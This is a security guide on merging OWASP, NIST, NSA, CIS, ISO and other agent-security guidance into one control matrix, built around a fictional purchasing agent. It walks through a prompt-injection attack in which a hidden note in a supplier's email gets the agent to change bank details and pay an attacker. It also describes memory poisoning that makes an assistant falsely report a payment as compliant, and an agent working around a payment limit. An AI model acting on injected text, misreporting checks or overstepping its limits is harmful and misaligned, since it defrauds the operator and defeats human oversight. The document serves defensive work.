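# Combining AI agent security frameworks from OWASP, NIST, NSA, CIS, ISO and others into one set of controls

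## What AI agents are and why their security guidance overlaps

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is any software or service that the agent can call to read data or act, such as an email account or a payment system. An attacker who gains influence over an agent may therefore be able to make it delete records, send out files or move money, as well as give bad answers.

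Many organisations publish guidance relevant to this problem, including OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security; two US government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA); the Center for Internet Security (CIS); and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They often recommend the same safeguards in different words. A company that works through five documents one at a time will check some safeguards five times, and may still miss one that appears only in a sixth. A company can avoid this with a control matrix, a table with one safeguard, or control, in each row and one source document in each column.

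### How an agent works

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent. It reads suppliers' emails, looks up orders and supplier records, and can approve payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, in their joint guidance on adopting agents, list the parts of such a system: a large language model, plus external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. In the purchasing agent they look like this:

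- The model reads text and produces text. Some of what it produces is a request to call a tool.
- The instructions come from the company: match each invoice to an order, and pay it if the amounts agree.
- The tools are the mailbox, the supplier database and the payment system.
- Memory holds notes that carry over between tasks, such as a supplier's usual payment terms.
- Permissions are whatever the agent's accounts and keys allow it to do in those systems.

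There may be other agents too, for example one that reads contracts and passes its findings to the purchasing agent.

The model has no direct access to the bank. Ordinary software combines the instructions, the relevant memory and the new email into one long text, called the context, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the software runs the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back. This repeats until the task is done.

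Many companies connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for linking AI applications to tools and data. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how a request travels. The model forms the request, a client library translates it into an MCP message, an MCP server matches the message to a registered tool, and the tool runs and returns a result up the same chain. The protocol leaves many decisions to whoever sets it up. Authorisation is optional, and the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely. Once a user has approved a server, it can often gain new capabilities without further approval.

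### How a supplier's email becomes a payment

Here is one way the purchasing agent could go wrong.

1. An attacker sends an email that imitates a real supplier. It carries a plausible invoice for an order the company did place. Under the signature, in small grey type, a note explains that the supplier has changed banks, that the accounts team has confirmed the new details, and that the record needs updating before payment.
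2. The agent calls its mailbox tool, which returns the whole email. The note now sits in the context beside the company's own instructions.
3. The model treats the note as part of the job. This is prompt injection: placing instructions in text an agent reads so that it does what an attacker wants.
4. The agent asks the supplier database, through MCP, to change the bank details. The database recognises the agent's credentials and makes the change.
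5. The agent compares the invoice with the order, finds that the amounts agree and approves the payment. The money goes to the attacker.
6. The log shows a known agent taking two permitted actions, so nobody notices until the real supplier asks for its money.

A model will often ignore a note like that, but not reliably enough for a payment process. In his slides *Agentic Security*, John Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes a real case of this mechanism called EchoLeak. Text hidden in an email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data using the victim's own permissions, without the victim clicking on anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical scenario even closer to the purchasing agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool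 in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Security people call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Filters on incoming text can help at steps 2 and 3, though the agencies describe input controls as only a partial mitigation. Steps 4 and 5 depend on what the agent has permission to do, which is easier to control. Under the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents, each user or program gets only the access that its task requires.

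OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* identifies three causes of this failure, and the purchasing agent has all of them. Its database tool can change bank details when the task only requires reading them (excessive functionality). Its account has permission to make that change (excessive permissions). It makes payments without anyone confirming them (excessive autonomy). In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises a person's email uses a plugin that can also send messages, and a read-only connection removes the problem. The purchasing agent is a harder case because its job is to pay suppliers. The company can still remove its right to edit bank details, limit it to existing payees and modest amounts, and send all other payments to a person. OWASP also advises checking authorisation in the downstream system instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do. The payment system should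 then refuse a forbidden payment regardless of the model's output.

Requiring a person to approve payments can also fail. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant relies on it when checking a supplier payment against policy and reports that the payment has passed. A finance operator trusts the report and approves the fraudulent payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading excludes approving payments.

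### The documents a security team meets

A team looking for guidance on the purchasing agent will find at least six kinds of document, which differ mainly in the questions they help a reader answer.

- Risk lists: what can go wrong? Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce ten risks, starting with "agent goal hijack", the category for the supplier's email.
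- Catalogues of attack techniques: how do attackers do it? ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE, gives each technique a number, so that T1003 always means stealing stored credentials from an operating system. MITRE's ATLAS does a similar job for attacks on AI systems.
- Control catalogues: which safeguards could an organisation put in place? The best-known is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually cited as SP 800-53.
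- Management-system standards: how should an organisation run its AI work, and who is responsible for what? ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. A reader would go to it to learn how to assign and review responsibility for the agent's payment limit, and would not find the limit there.
- Government guidance: what do national authorities advise doing now? The joint guidance from the Australian agency and its partners mixes risks, scenarios and recommended practices.
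- Certification schemes: what must an organisation show to an outside assessor? AIUC-1, a private standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), belongs here. Accredited auditors assess the controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC issues the certificate.

In practice, these kinds of document overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* puts a control and the instructions for auditing it on the same page. Other documents exist only to link two kinds. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, for example, links the least-privilege control in NIST's catalogue to the numbered ATT&CK techniques it protects against, including T1003.

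The advice diverges less than its many starting points would suggest. West, Hubbard and Friedman compared AI governance and risk frameworks for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and found "significant commonalities" in how the frameworks approach risk. They also found little existing work comparing the technical controls.

The guidance overlaps partly because an agent is still software with accounts and network connections, so the old safeguards still apply. It also overlaps because the organizations share people and draw on each other's documents. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher, sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agent list, along with people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, and that guide later became part of a European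 standard. The Australian agency and its partners list the UK code, the guide, the European work and OWASP's list as further reading. AIUC-1 also draws on earlier documents, and every requirement in it maps back to existing standards, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*. Agreement among five documents is therefore good reason to take a safeguard seriously, but it doesn't amount to five independent opinions.

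### One safeguard in several forms

Nearly all of these documents cover limits on what an agent may do, but how they present them depends on the type of document. OWASP's risk list describes a fault, excessive agency, and lists remedies for it.

NIST's catalogue lists this principle as control AC-6, Least Privilege. Under the control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation should give "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the access necessary for assigned tasks. A purchasing agent is such a process, so AC-6 covers it without mentioning AI. The catalogue is also general in that many entries contain blanks. FedRAMP's *Access Control* includes an enhancement of AC-6 in which each organisation must fill in the roles and security functions concerned. The document also lists the values that FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services,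 has chosen for some of the blanks.

AIUC-1 makes the safeguard auditable. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the standard. Requirement B006 covers actions outside an agent's authorised scope, and D003 covers unsafe tool calls. Under D003, the organisation restricts calls to approved functions and MCP servers, checks the parameters before execution, caps transactions and logs what happens. D004 calls for outside experts to test the tool calls at least every three months.

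These are the same safeguard at different levels of detail, and the detail matters for the purchasing agent. AC-6 contains nothing about amounts. The transaction cap in D003 would stop a very large fraudulent payment, but not a small one. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) suggests limiting permissions by resource, data and operation at the same time. A company could satisfy the general wording of AC-6, at least on paper, by considering only one of these.

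A control matrix puts the versions side by side. The sketch below covers three controls and four sources. So far, the team has read only AC-6 in the NIST catalogue.

| Common control | OWASP | NIST | Australian Signals Directorate | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only the tools and permissions its task needs | Recommends minimum tools, functions and permissions | AC-6 requires least privilege for users and processes | Recommends the minimum privileges for the task | B006 and D003 require limits on actions and tool calls |
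| A person approves high-impact actions before the agent takes them | Recommends it | Not yet read | Recommends it | D003 includes it as an optional measure |
| The organisation logs the agent's tool calls | Recommends it to limit damage, not to prevent it | Not yet read | Recommends it | D003 includes it as a core measure |

Even in a table this small, a tick in each cell would have hidden differences between the sources. For example, human approval is optional in AIUC-1, while the agencies want it before any high-impact action. A blank cell would also not show whether a source had not yet been read or had been read and contained nothing relevant. Each cell in a full matrix therefore records a mapping, which states how a passage in the source relates to the control.

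### Two things people call evidence

The cells in the sketch contain passages that recommend or require a control, which we call source support. They don't show whether any company has put the control in place or whether it works there. To show that, a company needs operating evidence, meaning records or test results from its own organisation.

People use "evidence" to mean both source support and operating evidence, sometimes in the same document. In an appendix to its submission, AIUC gives "illustrative AIUC-1 evidence" for each of the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices. Most of this is control names and numbers, which are source support. Elsewhere, the submission discusses an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence in that case is the configuration that restricts the agent's tools, the records of its calls, and the results of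 a test in which an assessor tries to make it exceed its authority. These become operating evidence once a company has collected them from its own system.

All four sources support the first row of the sketch for the purchasing agent, but the company's payment system might still have no limit set. Operating evidence for that row could include a dated export of the agent's permissions. Better evidence would be the result of a trial in which a tester sends the agent a false change of bank details and the systems behind it reject both the change and the payment. AIUC distinguishes between a control that is suitably designed and one that is operating effectively, and a trial like this helps tell them apart. For example, a payment cap may look sound in the settings while a second, forgotten tool lets the agent bypass it.

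Certificates need the same care. AIUC advises that certificates held by a provider do not by themselves show that a customer has configured a particular use properly. That caution carries some weight because AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. Auditing guidelines are also easy to misclassify. Under one Cloud Security Alliance guideline, the auditor looks for records of red teaming (simulated attacks) or penetration testing by independent specialists. The guideline is source support, and the test records, if the audited company has any, are the operating evidence.

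## Choosing the source documents and recording their versions

Each column in a real matrix needs a reason, because someone has to read every document in full, compare it with every row, and repeat some of that work when the publisher revises it. The worked matrix for the purchasing agent has six columns: OWASP's list for agents, the joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, NSA's information sheet on MCP, two guides from CIS, NIST's SP 800-53, and ISO/IEC 27001. The four-source sketch included AIUC-1, but this matrix leaves it out because nobody has asked this company for a certificate.

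### The order of selection

The company should start with the documents it must follow. For the purchasing agent, these could include privacy and payment law in the countries where the company operates, its bank's terms, the security schedules in its customers' contracts, its cyber-insurance policy and the model provider's terms of use. A lawyer should decide which apply. If the bank's terms require two people to approve any transfer above a certain amount, for example, the company should enter that clause in the matrix as a source passage and use it as the minimum for the row on human approval before consulting any voluntary guides.

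Companies in regulated industries should also check what their supervisors expect. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business, including payments (OCC, 2026). It has sixteen components, including human oversight, vendor risk, testing and internal audit. The framework isn't a statute, but a bank running the purchasing agent should expect examiners to ask about these areas, so it belongs in the matrix.

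Whether a document is binding often depends on who is reading it. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems. A cloud provider that wants their business meets it through FedRAMP, but a company that buys the provider's services can choose whether to follow it. ISO/IEC 27001 is voluntary until the company signs a contract promising certification. The team should therefore record each document's authority over its own company and the edition named in any contract. If a contract says only "ISO/IEC 27001" instead of "ISO/IEC 27001:2022", it may be unclear which edition applies once a new one appears.

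Guidance written for agents comes second. It is fairly short and shows the team which risks its existing security programme may have missed. General catalogues come third. SP 800-53 alone has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and a team that started there would spend weeks on controls for things like visitor records and emergency lighting before reaching any that cover an agent's payment tool. The catalogues still need columns because they are likely to list the company's existing safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five partner agencies, advises organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

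Many other documents will turn up later. A document should get its own column if it binds the company, if an outsider will ask the company to report against it, or if it adds a safeguard or useful detail that the other columns lack. The last criterion is hard to judge from a table of contents. A quick test is to map the document against ten existing rows and look for safeguards that fit none of them. A document that meets none of the three criteria can stay on the reading list.

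A team should use some documents only as leads to other sources, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-assisted "labs" papers, vendors' summaries and press releases. If one of these attributes a requirement to NIST, the team should find the requirement in NIST's own text and cite that, or drop it. The press release for OWASP's agent list (OWASP, 2025) highlighted "Agent Behavior Hijacking", but the first entry in the list is "agent goal hijack". Someone searching the list for the press release's wording would find nothing and might record the threat as missing.

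### What to record about each document

Small differences in dates and titles can lead a team to enter the same document in its matrix more than once. For example, NSA (2026) announced the joint agent guidance on April 30. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on May 1 under a slightly longer title, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives May 1 as the date of first publication. A team that collected the guidance from all three agencies could give it three columns and count one opinion three times.

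OWASP has two Top 10 lists that are easy to confuse. OWASP (2025) dates its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* to December 9, 2025, so people may cite it under either year. The other list, from an older series, covers applications built on large language models, and its current title carries the year 2025. The entry on excessive agency comes from the language-model list, so the OWASP cells in the earlier sketch are based on that list. The team has to look for matching passages in the agent list before carrying those cells over.

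A short register, kept next to the matrix, prevents most of this. For the joint guidance, an entry could look like this:

- Short name in the matrix: Careful Adoption.
- Title and other names: *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*; CISA's notice spells out "Artificial Intelligence (AI)".
- Publisher: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, with CISA, NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.
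- Version and date: no version number; May 1, 2026 (April 30 in NSA's release).
- Status: published guidance, no longer a draft.
- Authority over this company: none; voluntary.
- Audience: developers, vendors and operators of agents, with a note at the head of each main group of practices on who needs it most.
- Unit of content: an unnumbered bullet point under a heading.
- Access: free, under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0).
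- Copy: where the team keeps the file, the day it downloaded it, and the file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.

The unit of content determines how precisely a cell can point to its source. NIST numbers its controls, so "AC-6" is enough. The joint guidance contains more than a hundred unnumbered recommendations, so the team has to make up its own references, such as "Operating, Human in the loop, 2" for the second bullet under that heading, which is about approval before high-impact actions. Without such references, a colleague checking the cell a year later would have to search the whole document.

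A document's licence determines what the team can put in each cell of the matrix. The company can copy and adapt the joint guidance, which is under CC BY 4.0, if it gives credit. ISO sells its standards and restricts copying, so cells in the ISO column should hold a control number and a summary in the team's own words. Colleagues without a licensed copy can't check those cells against the original.

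Saving a copy of each source is worthwhile because publishers edit web pages in place. In October 2026, for example, NIST renamed a project on its existing page.

### The six columns

OWASP's agent list is the best-known starting point for agent security, but it has no legal force. According to OWASP, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year, and the expert board that evaluated the result included the European Commission. Many of the contributors sell security products for agents. So many people reviewed the list that this is no reason to distrust it, but the testimonials published with it are marketing and aren't evidence that its remedies work. Each of the ten entries describes a risk, so a common control will often match remedies under several entries, and the cell should cite all of them. OWASP's longer companion documents, including *Agentic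 AI Threats and Mitigations* and *A Practical Guide to Securing Agentic Applications*, can help when an entry is too brief to interpret, but they don't need their own columns.

The joint guidance is broader and covers designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The purchasing company is an operator because it buys its model and most of its software, so the practices on deployment and operation are meant mainly for it. The design practices are meant mainly for developers, but the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that operators consult them when buying an agent. The matrix should therefore record a passage on training models against hostile examples as a question for the supplier, not as a task for the company's own staff. An appendix to the guidance lists security measures that should exist before an agent is introduced, such as secure development practices and tested incident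 response plans. These belong to the baseline, the set of ordinary controls assumed to be in place already.

The agencies describe evaluation methods for agents as still evolving and advise organisations to assume, until standards mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly. The text carries weight as a statement of what a careful organisation would do because agencies from five governments signed it. It includes a disclaimer that the material is general and isn't legal advice.

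NSA's sheet covers only MCP, so its column in the matrix will have many blanks. It gets a column because the purchasing agent reaches its tools through MCP and the more general documents say little about the protocol. NSA gives nine recommendations under headings such as "Validate parameters" and "Constrain and sandbox tool execution". Each heading covers several distinct safeguards, so a cell should cite both the heading and the sentence. NSA wrote the sheet as part of its duties towards national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but anyone may use it, and it is advice for a purchasing company outside those groups.

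The register should also record which version of the MCP specification the sheet refers to in detail, the one dated November 25, 2025, because later versions may close some of the gaps the sheet describes. It should note too that the sheet refers readers to the joint guidance for general advice on agents, and that NSA co-wrote that guidance, so agreement between the two columns is not fully independent.

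The CIS column combines two 2026 guides from CIS, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* and the *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide*. The guides interpret version 8.1 of the existing CIS Critical Security Controls for agents and for MCP. Those Controls are a prioritised list of safeguards for ordinary IT, so a cell should give the number of the original safeguard and the guide's interpretation of it. This column is most useful to a company that already follows the CIS Controls, because it shows which existing safeguards need extending to cover the agent.

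CIS wrote the guides with two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence. According to CIS (2026), Astrix contributed expertise on agents, MCP servers and non-human identities, meaning the keys, tokens and service accounts that software uses to log in, and Cequence contributed experience in securing applications and their programming interfaces. Both companies have a commercial interest in these subjects, so if a recommendation about one of these subjects appears only in the CIS column, the team should check that it solves a problem the purchasing agent has. The same partners wrote a third guide, on language models, which a company building its own assistant might add.

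The MCP guide also shows why it helps to read sources in pairs. CIS describes how MCP is meant to work, with explicit permissions and auditable actions as defining characteristics, but NSA found that many actual implementations have no authentication at all. A team that read only the CIS page could underestimate the risk.

SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, belongs in the source list because it is detailed, free and numbered, and because many other documents refer to it. The version to record is 5.2.0, the release that NIST's own work on AI links to, since NIST has issued several releases under the name "Revision 5". The first row of the sketch took the wording of AC-6 from STIG Viewer, a third-party site, but the matrix should cite NIST's copy. The team also needs SP 800-53B to tell which of the thousand-odd entries NIST expects an ordinary system to have. This companion document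 sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a failure would do.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for running an information security programme, and its Annex A lists 93 reference controls. Each is often only a sentence or two long, and will usually support a common control in general terms without specifying its details. The table has an ISO column because customers ask for ISO certificates. A certified company doesn't have to adopt all 93 controls, but it must compare its own controls with the annex and write a "statement of applicability" explaining what it has included and left out. The team should start from that statement if there is one. The current text is the 2022 edition with a 2024 amendment on climate change, which doesn't alter Annex A.

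ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, shares the column and appears only where it adds something. For example, it adds an assessment of how an AI system affects people outside the organisation. If the purchasing agent wrongly withholds payments, a small supplier could be unable to pay its staff, and an ordinary security review would probably not consider that. The standard also adds the division of responsibility among the company, its suppliers and its customers. Cells from this standard should carry its number so that nobody assumes a 27001 certificate covers them.

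| Column | Version and date | Status and authority | Main audience | Unit to cite | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, agent list | "For 2026", dated December 9, 2025 | Published, voluntary | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | Risk and remedy | Free |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No version number, May 1, 2026 | Published, voluntary | Developers, vendors and operators | Unnumbered bullet | Free, CC BY 4.0 |
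| NSA, MCP sheet | Version 1.0, May 2026 | Published, voluntary for this company | Organisations adopting MCP | Heading and sentence | Free |
| CIS, agents and MCP guides | April 20, 2026, for CIS Controls v8.1 | Published, voluntary | Company security and IT teams | Numbered safeguard, as interpreted | Download from CIS |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Revision 5, release 5.2.0 | Final, binding on US federal agencies | Federal agencies, and anyone who adopts it | Control or enhancement | Free |
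| ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A, with 42001 | 2022 edition with 2024 amendment; 42001 from 2023 | Published, binding if a contract requires it | Any organisation | Numbered control | Paid |

The table has no column for law because the purchasing company is fictional and has no country. A real company would put its legal and contractual sources at the top.

### NIST's planned overlays for agents

NIST has not yet worked out what SP 800-53 means for agents, which makes the NIST column harder to fill. It plans to do so through a series of overlays for AI. An overlay is a set of additions and adjustments that adapts a general control catalogue to one kind of system. The overlays are optional, and NIST says organisations may use them in whole or in part.

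NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes five use cases, two of which concern agents. The single-agent case covers a system that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The multi-agent case covers several agents that coordinate their actions. The purchasing agent on its own is a single-agent system. Once a second agent reads contracts and passes its findings along, the company has a multi-agent system. The other three use cases cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI and the developers of AI systems.

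NIST's overlay project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST made the change because of a September 29 executive order that tells US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST hasn't altered its earlier documents, so they still use the old name. The NSA office that released the MCP sheet in May was called the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, according to NSA (2026), but by October it was signing documents as the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new names don't change any controls, but the register should list both old and new names because a search for only one will miss documents.

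NIST has so far published little that a matrix could cite. As of its October 20, 2026 update, the project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no draft overlay for agents. The outline, which NIST prepared for a workshop, deals with predictive AI, the kind that forecasts equipment failures or ranks job applicants. It also proposes an overview volume, IR 8605, and four overlays, IR 8605A to 8605D (NIST, 2026). The last overlay, 8605D, covers both single and multiple agents and is planned for release last, so it may be a long way off. NIST intended to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, but the October page doesn't list them. NIST hoped to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. A supplier that claims to comply with "NIST's agent overlay" should therefore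 have to identify the document it means.

The outline is still worth reading because the agent volume will presumably follow the same method. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI and maps each attack and mitigation to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use case. Tailoring can mean changing a control's wording, suggesting values for its blanks, or adding to its accompanying discussion.

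The outline makes modest changes to its eleven sample controls. It adds discussion to all eleven and suggests values for a blank in one, but leaves the wording of the controls unchanged. The added discussion for least privilege, for example, clarifies that the principle applies to AI agents as well as people. This is weak evidence that agents mostly need existing controls applied with more care, because the samples are for predictive AI and NIST has asked readers whether SP 800-53 needs new controls.

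In the outline, NIST also assumes that the organisation has already put in place the whole moderate baseline from SP 800-53B. Five of the eleven sample controls come from that baseline and are included because they need extra guidance for AI. The other six are outside it. The outline omits the many baseline controls that need no special treatment for AI. If the purchasing company adopted a finished overlay without the baseline, it would have guidance on threat modelling for AI but could lack ordinary safeguards. NIST has said it will revisit the baseline assumption after hearing from readers.

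Until a draft overlay for agents appears, the column should cite SP 800-53 itself, and the team should mark any interpretation for agents as its own. The register can list the overlay as "planned, no draft", with the date someone last checked.

### Documents that merit a column in some companies

Some well-known documents are not in the six columns because they address a different question or the purchasing company has no particular need for them. Another company could reasonably choose different documents.

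NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, covers the trustworthiness of AI systems broadly, including fairness and safety as well as security. It describes outcomes and leaves the choice of safeguards to the organisation, so most of its cells in a control matrix would be vague. It merits a column when a board, customer or regulator wants reports in its terms. Companies that already report against NIST's Cybersecurity Framework might prefer NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which follows that framework's structure. NIST released the profile in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, ahead of a first full draft for public comment, so any column for it should be marked provisional.

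ISO/IEC 27090 was published on October 14, 2026, according to its record (ISO/IEC, 2026) in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute, which sells the text. It covers security threats specific to AI systems and is meant for organisations that develop or use them. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including poisoned training data, stolen models and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. According to IsecT, the standard deals almost entirely with deliberate attacks and largely ignores accidents and insiders. It would therefore cover the fraudulent supplier's email, but probably not an agent that pays the same invoice twice by mistake. A company that trains or hosts its own models and already works with ISO standards has good reason to add it. The purchasing company rents its model, so much of the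 advice is for the model's supplier.

The numbered attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS fit better in an extra field on each row than in a column of source support. The field would record which techniques a control should stop, which is useful to whoever tests the controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that it concentrates on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks peculiar to agents. NIST is working on that gap in a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until December 18, 2026. The draft continues the taxonomy from which NIST is deriving its overlays, and NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. Vassilev also helped review OWASP's agent list, so some agreement between the two documents would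 be unsurprising.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains for AI services in the cloud. It is a strong candidate for a company that sells AI services, because customers may send questionnaires based on it, or for one that wants to use the matrix's auditing guidelines. For a buyer running one agent, it would add a lot of reading, and the other columns already cover much of the same material.

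AIUC-1 is worth a column if a customer or insurer asks for the certificate, or if the company is choosing between agent suppliers and one of them holds it. It is also more specific about tool calls than most of the six, which is why it was useful in the sketch. A team that wants those details can add AIUC-1 for the relevant rows only. The team should record that the AIUC-1 text comes from AIUC's July 2026 submission, and check for a later version before relying on it.

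EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The joint guidance's reading list includes version 2.1.1. A company selling AI products in Europe should consider adding a column for the standard, and should add one if a customer's contract names it. The standard grew out of the UK government's code of practice, so having a column for each would mostly count the same requirements twice. The company should pick whichever its customers cite.

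*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is less relevant to the purchasing agent than it first appears. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, from preparation to public reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the three agencies note that the practices may also apply to companies deploying such agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. That would include an agent that found its own way around a payment limit to finish a task, but not the supplier's email, because an attacker wrote the instructions in it. If the company gives its agent longer tasks and less supervision, this document should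 be among the first it reconsiders.

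## Choosing the common control set and writing its controls

After settling the matrix's columns, a team can take the rows from a general security catalogue or a set written for AI, or write its own short list. In its circumstances, the purchasing company should write its own, but many companies have good reasons to choose differently.

### Three places to get the rows

The main advantage of a general catalogue, such as SP 800-53 or the CIS Controls, is that people already use it. Auditors know the control numbers, staff already maintain the safeguards, and the agent becomes one more system to check. The Center for Internet Security's *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments* promotes the Controls' companion guides as a way to secure AI "without introducing a new framework". The number of relevant controls can also be manageable. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for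 AI Agent Governance*, which maps a Microsoft toolkit to the CIS Controls, treats 42 of the 153 safeguards as relevant to agents.

A company that uses SP 800-53 rows could also adopt NIST's planned overlays more easily, because the overlays should use control numbers the company already has.

General catalogues have no obvious row for some problems peculiar to agents. The closest control in SP 800-53 to prompt injection is probably SI-10, which requires checking that input is valid, but the fraudulent supplier's email is a valid email. A team can interpret SI-10 broadly enough to cover it, but a colleague who sees only the control number will miss that interpretation. Catalogue rows suit companies that already report against the catalogue, such as a supplier to the US government or a mid-sized firm that runs its security on the CIS Controls.

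Control sets written for AI fill this gap. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the latest release of the Cloud Security Alliance's set, which has grown from 243 to 247 control objectives and includes one on prompt injection. The set comes with a 320-question assessment and separate guidance for each role, from model provider to AI customer. It also contains all of the Alliance's older cloud catalogue, so a company that uses that catalogue can extend it. The set suits a company that sells AI services or runs many AI systems. The purchasing company has only one rented model and one agent, so it would spend much of its time marking rows "not applicable".

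AIUC-1 is much shorter, with 49 controls under six risks in the January 2026 version, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. It is short partly because it leaves physical security, staffing, employees' devices and business continuity to ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (a common type of audit report on a service provider's controls), as Bregkou points out. *What is AIUC-1*, a page by the consultancy CompliancePoint, suggests the standard for agents that deal with customers, have access to confidential data or handle critical workflows. The purchasing agent arguably does the last two, so AIUC-1 rows would be a defensible choice. The drawback is that AIUC revises the standard often, with versions issued in January, in the second quarter and on July 15 of this year. Each new version could change the wording of the rows even if every other document stayed the same.

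If the company writes its own list of controls, the list can fit on one page that the purchasing manager can read, and each row can have one person responsible for it. This also avoids favoring one source. If a team takes its rows from one document, that document will match them perfectly and all the others will seem to have gaps. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect. It compares AI security frameworks on seven dimensions that Cisco chose, and Cisco's own framework is the only one with a "Yes" on all seven.

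No customer or auditor will recognise "control 7" from a home-made list, and whatever the list's writers forget becomes a gap. Keeping the original control numbers in the cells helps with recognition, because the company can still report in SP 800-53 terms. The list also depends on basic security already being in place. A company that doesn't patch its servers or back up its data should adopt the CIS Controls first, since a list about agents won't cover either.

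A short list suits the purchasing company well because it has one agent, an ordinary security programme and six source documents, none of which it must prioritise over the others.

### Whether to merge the documents at all

Chang and colleagues argue for consolidation because existing frameworks each cover "only slices" of the problem. Their new taxonomy lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It is useful for planning tests, but it also gives a company one more document to reconcile with the rest. A control matrix instead sorts existing recommendations and should add few of its own.

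One objection to a common set is that the documents differ for good reasons. West and colleagues found that high-level governance frameworks and operational ones differ in focus, scope and audience, and complement each other. If a team reduces OWASP's account of how an attacker takes over an agent's goal to a row called "untrusted input", it loses the explanation of how the attack works. CIS says it published separate guides for models, agents and MCP because treating them as a single security surface would "blur critical boundaries". A manager given a table of twelve controls will also want every row marked complete.

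Failures also come from combinations of weaknesses, which a matrix can hide because each weakness may look tolerable in its own row. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up, and an attacker compromises it. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents. The agencies consider component-by-component analysis insufficient for agents and recommend methods that examine the whole system.

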